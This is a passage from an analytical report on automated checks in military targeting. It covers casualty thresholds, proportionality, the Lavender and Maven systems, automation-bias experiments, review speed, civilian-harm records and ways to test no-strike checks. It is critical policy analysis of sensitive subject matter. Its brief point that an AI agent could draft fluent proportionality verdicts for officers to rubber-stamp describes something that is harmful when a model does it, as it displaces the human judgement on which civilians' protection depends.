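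A command could set a higher NCV for a warehouse of rockets than for one of uniforms, much as US forces set different values for bin Laden and a junior commander. That helps, but the command has to judge a whole category of targets in advance. If the rockets in one warehouse are rusted and useless, the higher limit still applies, and someone has to notice that the strike would gain almost nothing.

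The NCV also applies to each strike separately. If the NCV is 5, a command can carry out 100 strikes with an estimate of 3 casualties each without referring any of them to a higher authority, even though the expected total is 300. If faster checks let the command carry out 1,000 such strikes, the expected total rises to 3,000, still with no referrals. An NCV that gave senior officials reasonable oversight of a slow campaign could give them very little in a fast one.

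### Why the Pentagon dropped it

The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018. Spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon attributed their removal from the estimation method to lessons reflected in the classified C edition of the instruction. The comparison with an NCV at level 5 therefore belongs to the 2015 edition, and the public texts don't show what replaced it or whether commanders still set casualty limits in their own orders.

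Howard also said it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how much any one estimating tool reduces civilian casualties. If so, it is hard to see how the department measured the effectiveness of NCVs.

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and then led the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, wanted to keep NCVs or something like them. She argued that a command entering a new conflict needs to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable, and that without a number "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said that commanders who fight from the air are often too cut off from the people below to think about them unprompted. He also said there was strong evidence that lower NCVs led to better outcomes for civilians. That seems plausible, but a government that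 sets a low NCV usually gives other cautious orders too, so the lower NCV may not fully explain the better outcomes.

Gersten's objection begins with the first night of the war in Afghanistan, on 7 October 2001. A Predator drone spotted the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car with four people around him. Gersten's team took the four for bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command said nobody could prove they weren't civilians and stopped the strike. Several months later, by Gersten's account, the command held a conference to set numbers that would settle such arguments in the commander's favour. He imagined the general replying, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in," meaning that four possible civilian deaths fell within the limit of six.

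On this account, officers wanted the number partly as permission from the start. Gersten still came to think the number was a mistake, because it replaced a commander's judgement about proportionality, often made in seconds, with a figure fixed beforehand. He also recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100".

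If Austin always agreed, the referral was a weak check. But Gersten still had to wake a general and tell him how many civilians might be hurt, which is roughly the conversation Holewinski wanted. A program that requested and received approval electronically within seconds would remove even that conversation.

David Deptula, a retired general, said that an NCV of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, the military adviser to PAX, asked what good the limit was if nobody compared the estimates with actual deaths. He said that when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, staff used old census figures, which biased the models. His complaint applies equally to a commander who weighs the same estimate without an NCV. Woods said he might have been less concerned about the NCV's removal if the estimates had been properly calibrated.

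A very strict limit can also put pressure on the estimate, as the zero-casualty criterion may have done at Hawija.

### Could a program do the weighing?

Without a threshold, the commander must still answer the legal question of whether the harm would be excessive. Many lawyers argue that no program can answer it, because proportionality compares unlike things, depends on context, and is a matter for a reasonable commander's judgement. These premises don't all support the same conclusion.

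No common unit measures both a child's life and the loss of a rocket launcher. A developer could invent an exchange rate, such as two civilian deaths per launcher, but the law doesn't set one, so the developer would be making the legal judgement while writing the code. Defenders of automation can reply that commanders also compare unlike things, and that a model could learn from their past decisions. But the model would learn what commanders approved, including their mistakes, because there is no record of correct answers to train it on.

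The value of a target also depends on circumstances. Destroying a bridge might decide a battle if it happens the day before an enemy column crosses, but might achieve nothing the day after, though the strike would endanger the same families on either day. To judge the target's value, a program would need to know the commander's plan, the enemy's other routes and much else. The objection that a program can't know these things is weaker now that language models can read orders and intelligence reports. Some of what matters will never be in a document, but people face that practical limit too.

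Lawyers usually test a decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I accepts that judging proportionality is partly subjective and relies on commanders' common sense and good faith. Even if a program agreed with experienced commanders in 99 of 100 test cases, the officer who approved a strike would still be responsible for it, and couldn't defend a plainly excessive attack by citing the program's test record.

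However good the software gets, this last argument still supports the claim that commanders have a duty to judge proportionality themselves. That claim is narrower than "proportionality cannot be automated", because a program might often reach the same verdict as a good commander.

### The number on the screen

The natural reply is to have software produce the estimate and a person weigh it, which is also the official US position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the estimate as one input among many and say that other factors may outweigh it.

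Critics answer that a displayed number influences how an officer weighs a strike. In what psychologists call anchoring, people who see a number first tend to keep their later judgements close to it, even when they learn something new. An officer who reads "3 expected, limit 5" may feel there is room to spare, while one who reads only "3" is more likely to ask what the strike would gain. Harm that the method doesn't count, such as a town losing its only clinic, is also easy to forget because the display leaves it out.

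An agent could go further and draft the weighing of harm against advantage itself. A language model can easily write "the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the anticipated advantage" about either the rockets or the uniforms and give fluent reasons, and the officer would then be editing that conclusion instead of forming their own.

Hiding the estimate would be worse. At al-Jadida, where nobody had made a fresh estimate, Richardson's impression that the building was probably empty anchored him just as firmly. A more promising approach is to have the officer write down what the strike would gain, and roughly how much civilian harm would be too much, before the software displays the estimate. This takes a minute or two and leaves a record of what the officer thought, but an officer in a hurry might write the same sentence every time.

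### What officers said about Gaza

The most detailed public evidence on whether a casualty threshold comes to be treated as permission is from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call, citing intelligence sources, reported that the military had used an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people to assassinate. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the military had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

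In text archived by the AI Incident Database, two of the sources said the army decided in the first weeks of the war to permit killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative Lavender marked. The military had not previously authorised any civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. The sources said that on several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate a battalion or brigade commander.

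One source said the staff who approved these targets often served only as a "rubber stamp". Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), a summary of the investigation, reports the source's estimate that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. That is enough time to compare an estimate with a limit, but too little for anyone to weigh one man's value as a target against the lives of his family and neighbours.

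The New York Times published its own investigation that December. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the investigation found that immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, in earlier wars with Hamas the air force could strike only when it knew there would be no civilian casualties. The change also let forces attack militants at home with their families, rather than only when they were alone outside.

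Software made that easier. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that +972 described another system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a man marked by Lavender came home. Such alerts tend to lead to strikes when the most bystanders are in the building.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. It denied using AI to identify operatives and described Lavender as "simply a database", according to The Conversation. It told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precautions. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the military also denied the New York Times' allegations.

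Both investigations report a figure of about 20, but they describe different rules. In the New York Times' version, the number works much like an NCV, because it sets the limit on what mid-ranking officers may approve themselves. They could still have been expected to weigh each strike. In +972's version, the army had in effect done the weighing once for all junior operatives, regardless of each one's military value. A written order could contain the same number in both cases, so the difference would lie in what officers did when an estimate fell below it. The account of 20-second reviews suggests that at least some officers treated a lower estimate as permission to strike, but it comes from an unnamed source and doesn't show how common this was.

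Casualty counts don't settle the matter either, because they record results, while a limit applies to the casualties officers expected. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the New York Times used Airwars' record of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people to show the effect of the change. Those figures fit a policy of accepting heavy casualties, but actual deaths can be very different from what officers expected, as they were at Hawija.

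A limit of 20 also means little if the estimate is poor. The version of the Reuters story on the news site Nukta mentions a "crude statistical model" for assessing the risk to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a separate tool that used mobile phone locations to monitor evacuation. Its map divided Gaza into 620 sections, coloured by how many residents had left. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, so a section averages roughly 0.6 square kilometres and can contain hundreds of buildings.

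Suppose staff used such a map to estimate the harm from a strike. If a building normally housed 20 people and 75% of its section had left, they would expect 5 people inside. That estimate would pass a limit of 20, but the real number could be zero, or 35 if relatives from other districts had moved in. Garlasco has worked on replacing old census figures with phone data, which would show that a district has emptied, but somebody still needs to look at a single building to find out how many people are inside.

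### Dual use and doubt

Someone has to decide who and what is civilian before anyone can count civilians. In the Mullah Omar case, the estimate was four if the people around the car were civilians and zero if they were bodyguards. With an NCV of 2, that judgement would have determined whether the strike went to a higher authority. Neither the NCV nor a no-strike list could have shown whether the people were civilians or bodyguards.

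According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, for example because a man had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited his phone number. Suppose a force strikes 100 men marked by a system with that error rate, and expects each strike to kill three bystanders. Ten of the men are civilians, and the strikes on them kill 40 civilians, including the men themselves, for no military gain. The collateral damage estimate for each of those ten strikes is still three, because it counts only bystanders, on the assumption that the man is a legitimate target.

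Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. With an average error rate of 10%, some identifications can be nearly certain and others little better than guesses, so a program that sorts people into targets and civilians needs a cut-off applied to each individual. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how much doubt the force will accept. A configuration file is a poor place for that decision, because an officer approving a strike may never learn what the cut-off is.

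Dual-use targets raise a similar problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make commanders responsible for determining a site's predominant function from current intelligence and deciding whether it has lost its protection. The rules of engagement then determine whether forces may attack it. A "dual-use" label in a database only records a decision made on a particular day. For example, a power station that supplied an air-defence radar in March may supply only homes and a hospital by June.

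Even with a correct label, the commander still has to do most of the weighing. Suppose three night-shift workers are inside the power station and no other civilians are within range. The estimate is 3, the same as for the rockets and the uniforms. It doesn't include patients who may die when the hospital loses power, or people who may fall ill when the water pumps stop. The Red Cross and many lawyers would count such harm if it was reasonably foreseeable, while the US Law of War Manual excludes remote harm. A program could list everything the station supplies, which would be very useful to a commander, but it couldn't determine which of the resulting harms the law counts, because governments haven't agreed on that.

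## What happens to human review when the checks run fast

Weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes time, and fast software could give an officer more time to do it. But it also lets a command approve more targets with the same staff, in which case each target may get less thought than before. There is some evidence on which happens, though less than either side of the debate tends to suggest.

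### The two cases

The first argument for the reliability of automated checks is that a program can check every target, including one that arrives at four in the morning, and applies the same rule to the thousandth as to the first. If it has access, it can search more reports than any analyst could read. It can also log the no-strike list and radius it used, along with the result, so investigators can reconstruct the check later.

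Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" people could also hand over the technical detail and spend more time on complying with the laws of war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a similar case in March 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote his promise that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot, while AI does in seconds work that took hours or days.

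Critics expect the same features to turn the checks into box-ticking. If nearly every target comes back marked "no conflicts", staff may stop looking for protected sites, such as clinics, that aren't on any list. Commanders may use the time saved to carry out more strikes. When a strike kills civilians, everyone involved can use the log to show that they completed the check. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement may become "increasingly procedural" when commands measure success by speed and scale.

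An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a version of the problem that is harder to notice. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In a command that values tempo above all, the software may have removed some options before the commander looks. A list check could fail in the same way if a filter ranked a clinic too low to display. The article attributes this to the institution rather than the software, because the institution decides whether people who slow things down are doing their job or getting in the way.

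### Consistency and extra data

Software is more consistent than tired people, but as the Minab strike showed, that is worth little when the record is wrong.

Searching more data can produce more targets as well as more warnings. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, but image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, takes this account from *Project Maven*, a book by journalist Katrina Manson. The attack killed two men who were driving a friend home from work at an olive press, and the friend lost his right arm. The US military rejected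 the survivor's claim.

The software correctly detected a vehicle that the people had missed, but it couldn't establish who was inside. If it had missed the vehicle too, there might have been no attack.

Maven also misidentifies objects. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that in US military tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts. In deserts its accuracy can fall below 30%, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf's range of 30% to 60% may come from these figures, and the software has probably improved since then. Such errors matter for any check that relies on AI to find signs of civilians in drone footage.

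### Do officers defer to the software?

Researchers have tested for both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports the two newest experiments, which involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tested how a close replica of an AI system used in targeting affected decisions about strikes. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

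*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

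The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because a person can be wary of AI in general and still approve the wrong building. According to the abstract, the extra detail led to more thoughtful evaluation, but if that detail came from the same outdated record as the recommendation, it would make a wrong target more convincing.

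Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes directly. In May 2025 they tested whether 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at the aircraft. After answering, the cadet usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an identical 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

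In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to get the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and her colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. They also scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but not for everything else that changed between 2022 and 2025.

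The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all of the easy rounds involving AI. There were about 524 of these, since the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI. The 45% therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

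The researchers also found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. That difference is sensible if the testing covered whatever might be wrong, but accreditation of a damage-estimation tool doesn't cover who is in the buildings.

Older experiments found more deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in 2024, found that random feedback from an AI-guided robot reduced participants' accuracy by about 20% in two simulations of such decisions. Participants were less willing to reverse their decision when they had identified someone as a civilian than when they had identified an enemy. That is reassuring when a system recommends killing a particular person. But a no-strike list check makes no such recommendation, so when it finds no match,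 the reviewer may feel there is nothing to resist.

In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment, participants had to pick a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody picked person C unprompted. When the researchers told another group that AI had identified C, 35% picked C, saying they trusted AI and believed it didn't make mistakes. The effect is very large, but the participants had little other information, and people in 2026 have seen AI make a lot more mistakes.

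### What the experiments leave out

None of these results applies directly to trained analysts. Analysts know their work better than cadets looking at aircraft for a few seconds, and they can look things up or phone someone. They are also answerable for real deaths. All of this should make them more careful. But they may use the same tool for months, while the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes.

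Long use matters because a good tool is rarely wrong, so people get used to trusting it. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A program that is wrong half the time, like the adviser in the aircraft test, keeps people alert.

In the earlier invented example, the program would clear 984 of 1,000 targets, 4 of them wrongly. A reviewer who looked at 20 cleared targets a day would see a wrongly cleared one about once every 12 days, and nothing on the screen would distinguish it from the others.

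Psychologists call following a wrong recommendation an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft test measured only errors of commission. The main danger in a list check is an error of omission, in which an analyst sees no warning and doesn't look for the clinic.

Some evidence from real operations suggests that people rely on warnings that never come. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike. Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza also suggest this, though Kahn and her colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

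Aversion to automated output can also kill civilians. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. An analyst who has dismissed a hundred false alarms could also dismiss a correct no-strike warning.

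### A thousand targets in a day

Tech Brew reports that Maven helped pick and prioritise around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran. One reviewer working without a break would have had about 1.4 minutes per target (1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets). Twenty reviewers splitting the list would have had about 29 minutes per target. An Army team of 20 using Maven reportedly matched the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

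Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a target. Staff may have vetted many of the fixed sites months or years before the war, leaving only the ranking and a last check for the first day. A lawyer, an analyst and a commander may each have looked at the same target, and a commander may have approved some targets in batches. The number of reviewers isn't public. An average would also hide the difference between a missile silo in the desert, which might need two minutes, and a building next to a street of houses.

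Earlier vetting is only partly reassuring. It can establish what a building was and who used it at the time, but someone still has to check whether that has changed. The Minab school had been through several reviews before the war.

Reviewers would have much less time at the speed officials advertise. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, according to Airwars. Those decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. If twenty people split the review of all 1,000 evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

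How the saved time is used depends on how many targets the command wants. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team has 4,800 working minutes a day and each target takes 60 minutes of searching and 20 minutes of judgement, so the team can handle 60 targets a day. Software then cuts the searching to almost nothing.

| Targets a day | Minutes of judgement for each |
|---|---|
| 60, as before | 80 |
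| 240 | 20 |
| 480 | 10 |

At 60 targets, the reliability case holds, because people have four times as long to think about each one as they did with the slow search. With the same software and 480 targets, they have half as long as they did with the slow search.

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that commanders will tend to use the extra capacity. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find them all. Attacking more of these targets could increase destruction enormously without any single strike breaking the law. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in speed by comparing a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day.

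Shereshevsky says himself that this argument is theoretical. He also leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would hold back without such systems or strike as much as its staff could manage. As one remedy, he and Shany consider presuming that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This would give a casualty threshold legal force, which the NCV never had. Shereshevsky acknowledges that it could also encourage a defender to put more of its forces among civilians.

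### What the record can prove

One of the stronger arguments for automation is that it produces better records, but a strike in Iraq shows how little of the record may survive. In February 2024 a US air strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. US forces attacked more than 85 targets that night. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

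Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that staff had used AI at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer, if true, makes the first weak evidence that AI was not used.

Central Command may still have a log of the list check for that strike, since the question was about how staff chose the target. But if investigators can't establish which software was involved, they can't find out what it displayed or left out. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessments have not so far covered the technology used in targeting. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label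 would help investigators if it stayed attached through to the strike file.

A fuller record could also make it easier to defend a bad decision. An automated log would have supported Central Command's chief of targets when he insisted that his staff had followed the rules at Hawija. But the log would be much harder to use as a defence if it also recorded that an officer had approved the target eight seconds after opening it.

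### Fewer people to question the result

The Pentagon cut the staff whose job was to prevent and investigate civilian harm while it was expanding its use of Maven. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine in early 2025 and has hired nobody since, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which relays reporting by The Intercept. Remaining staff said they weren't allowed to investigate incidents such as the Minab strike. Central Command's team was down to one person, and cuts at Southern Command left its team unable to establish the full extent of civilian harm in the January 2026 operation that seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro.

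A defence official claimed that Maven gives people in the places US forces attack a "better layer of protection". Wes Bryant, who formerly led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, replied that the department had kept a small part of the programme mostly so it could say it was following the law. He said the centre now had "little to no influence" on operations. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the cuts endangered civilians and made service members' jobs harder and riskier.

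The official has a point about scale. Forty people could never have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, and software can at least put every listed clinic on a planner's map. But no one has publicly compared Maven with the staff who left, and much of their work was different because it came after a strike, when they found out who had died and tried to get commands to change what they did next. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell after analysts did that kind of work. A faster campaign needs more of it, and a system for choosing targets faster doesn't replace it.

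Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and publish an account after a strike gravely harms civilians. He says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. A fault that killed civilians on the first day could therefore have affected thousands of later strikes before anyone was required to look for it.

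### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept sought more direct evidence than experiments and staff numbers by comparing reported civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's book, US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi used the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

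| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, which leaves 19 for the higher rate of harm per strike. The difference in rates could easily be due to chance because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

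Maven was one of several changes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants, according to The Intercept (2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the new rules let lower levels of command authorise strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more extensively.

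The surge began before Maven was introduced. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Nearly all of that year fell before Maven's introduction. The looser rules were also in force for the last nine months of Shabibi's "before" period, so his comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's.

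The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. US Africa Command accepts that it has killed a total of six civilians in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Guardian figures cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The official count would leave too few deaths to compare.

Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. He mainly argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase. They also concern early software for spotting objects in drone video, so they can't show what an automated list check would do.

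A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". To test that claim, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with strikes in the same months that didn't. The Pentagon keeps that information classified, and Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that the Pentagon may not have it for some strikes.

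## How an automated check could be tested and audited

A command can find out how often its own checks fail without using classified strike records. It can plant a fictional school in an exercise and count how often staff approve a strike on it. Before testing, engineers have to decide what the software should do when something goes wrong, and the failures at Kunduz and Minab suggest five requirements.

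### Five requirements

The program should hold a target when data are missing, as they were on the aircraft at Kunduz, including when the no-strike list is unavailable or out of date. The delay would be worst when an enemy jams communications, because every target might then be on hold at once, so commanders would insist on an emergency setting to override the hold. If staff turn that setting on in the first week of a war and leave it on, the program will no longer hold targets for missing data, even if the manual still requires it. Keeping a dated copy of the list at each headquarters would make such emergencies rarer.

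The program should also show the age and source of every record, which might have helped at Minab. The age should be counted from when someone last examined the building, because a clerk could quickly make thousands of old records look new by saving the files again. Engineers could prevent this by requiring a new image or report before the date can change, but analysts would have to find one. At first, many records might have no reliable date, and if this triggers a warning on nearly every target, staff will learn to click past it.

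A blank result can mean that analysts searched a district and found no protected sites, or that nobody has searched it. The program should display "no conflict found" in the first case and "no data" in the second. To distinguish them, it needs a record of where and when analysts have searched, which a list of sites doesn't provide. Whoever maintains this record could mark a whole province as searched when an analyst has covered only its capital.

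Overriding a warning should require a written reason. CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. If they had been required to write down why, investigators could read their reasons, and an officer who couldn't think of one might have asked for a new photograph. Troops under fire may not have the minute or two it takes to write a reason, so an officer could give it by voice and staff could write it up. A drop-down menu would be quicker, but officers would soon choose "operational necessity" nearly every time. An auditor can look for the same reason given repeatedly, or for an officer who has overridden all 40 warnings he received.

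Finally, anyone involved in a strike should be able to report a protected site, whether or not they have access to the database. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the database. A report should put the target on hold until a named person has resolved it. Some reports will be wrong, and each one takes time to check. The system would be useless if one overworked officer received all the reports and closed them without checking. To guard against that, a command could count how many reports led to a corrected record and tell the people who sent them what happened.

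### Two checks that read the same record

After a failure, a command may add a second check. Suppose each of the two checks misses 5% of protected sites. If their errors are independent, both miss the same site 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Out of 1,000 protected sites, one check alone would miss 50 on average, and the two together would miss 2.5. But if all the errors come from wrong records that both checks use, both miss the same 50 sites, and the second check catches none of the sites the first one missed.

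Most real pairs of checks probably share some of their errors but not all. Suppose 4% of protected sites have a wrong record that defeats both checks, and each check also misses 1% of the remaining sites through unrelated mistakes. Each check then misses about 5% of sites, but the pair together misses just over 4%. Adding a third or fourth check that reads the same records can't bring the figure below 4%.

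Testers can measure whether two checks make independent errors by giving both the same 400 protected sites. If each misses 20 and the errors are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they have 16 in common, the checks share a weakness, and the command should look for another source of information instead of adding another check that uses the same one.

A new photograph, a public map or a phone call to an aid group could each contradict the record. But a second source can easily lose its independence. If a contractor changes the public map to agree with the military database, the map can no longer reveal the database's mistakes. A human reviewer, like a checking agent, should judge the photograph before seeing the record's label, though many buildings have no distinctive features from above.

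### Testing people and software together

In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' tests show little about how an officer will use a model under pressure, because the companies mostly compare their models with competitors' or demonstrate them in controlled conditions. Shoker and Dorsey want the model tested together with its data and interface, the people using it, the command structure and the pace of work. They would also require governments to prove, before deployment, that such a system can operate within the law.

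Tests of an automated check should include inaccurate records. Maven could have performed perfectly in a test on accurate records, and the results would still have given no hint of what would happen at Minab. Requiring a new tool to meet a standard of proof before it is used is harder to apply, because nobody has shown that the manual process meets that standard either. If only new tools have to prove themselves, a command may keep an old method that is worse. A fairer test would run both methods on the same cases and compare the total number of sites missed as well as the error rate, since a faster system may handle many more targets and could miss more sites even with a lower error rate.

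The cases could imitate failures that have already happened, along with some from the warehouse example.

| What testers plant in the exercise | Failure it imitates | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A crew reads out the coordinates of a listed hospital | Kunduz | Headquarters stops the attack |
| A school with an old military label | Minab | Someone examines a new image and removes the target |
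| An embassy that has moved | Belgrade | Someone finds it at its new address |
| A clinic that appears only in an aid group's report | The warehouse | The clinic reaches the approving officer's summary |
| A broken connection to the no-strike list | A blank screen that looks like a clear result | The program displays "no data" and holds the target |
| A night strike with the daytime population entered | The warehouse | Someone corrects the entry before approval |

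Testers would run these cases at several speeds, giving reviewers perhaps 80, 20 and then 10 minutes per target. If the miss rate jumps at 10 minutes, the command has found a limit on how fast it can safely work. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because staff who rarely override a warning may have excellent software or may be accepting whatever it displays. Testers therefore need to count how often staff override a correct warning and how often they follow a false one.

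Testers who plant protected sites, such as schools, among the targets in an exercise should keep them rare, because people who expect many will look for them. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of protected sites, testers need about 300 planted sites and no misses (0.99 to the 300th power is about 5%). At 20 planted sites per 1,000 targets, that takes 15,000 targets. Software can check that many overnight, but a staff can't, so tests that include people will usually give less precise estimates. The planted sites must also stay out of live target lists, where they could lead to a real strike.

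Agents also need to be tested on repeated runs of the same case with small changes to the input. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that such changes can substantially alter the output of statistical AI systems, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Testers could run the warehouse case 100 times, varying the spelling of the clinic's name or the order of the reports. If the agent finds the clinic in 93 runs, it misses it in seven, and testers could not have learned that from a single successful run.

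US exercises don't yet seem ready for this kind of testing. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) calls their lack of realism about civilians a "ubiquitous gap". An exercise that doesn't simulate a town realistically can't test whether staff would notice a clinic there.

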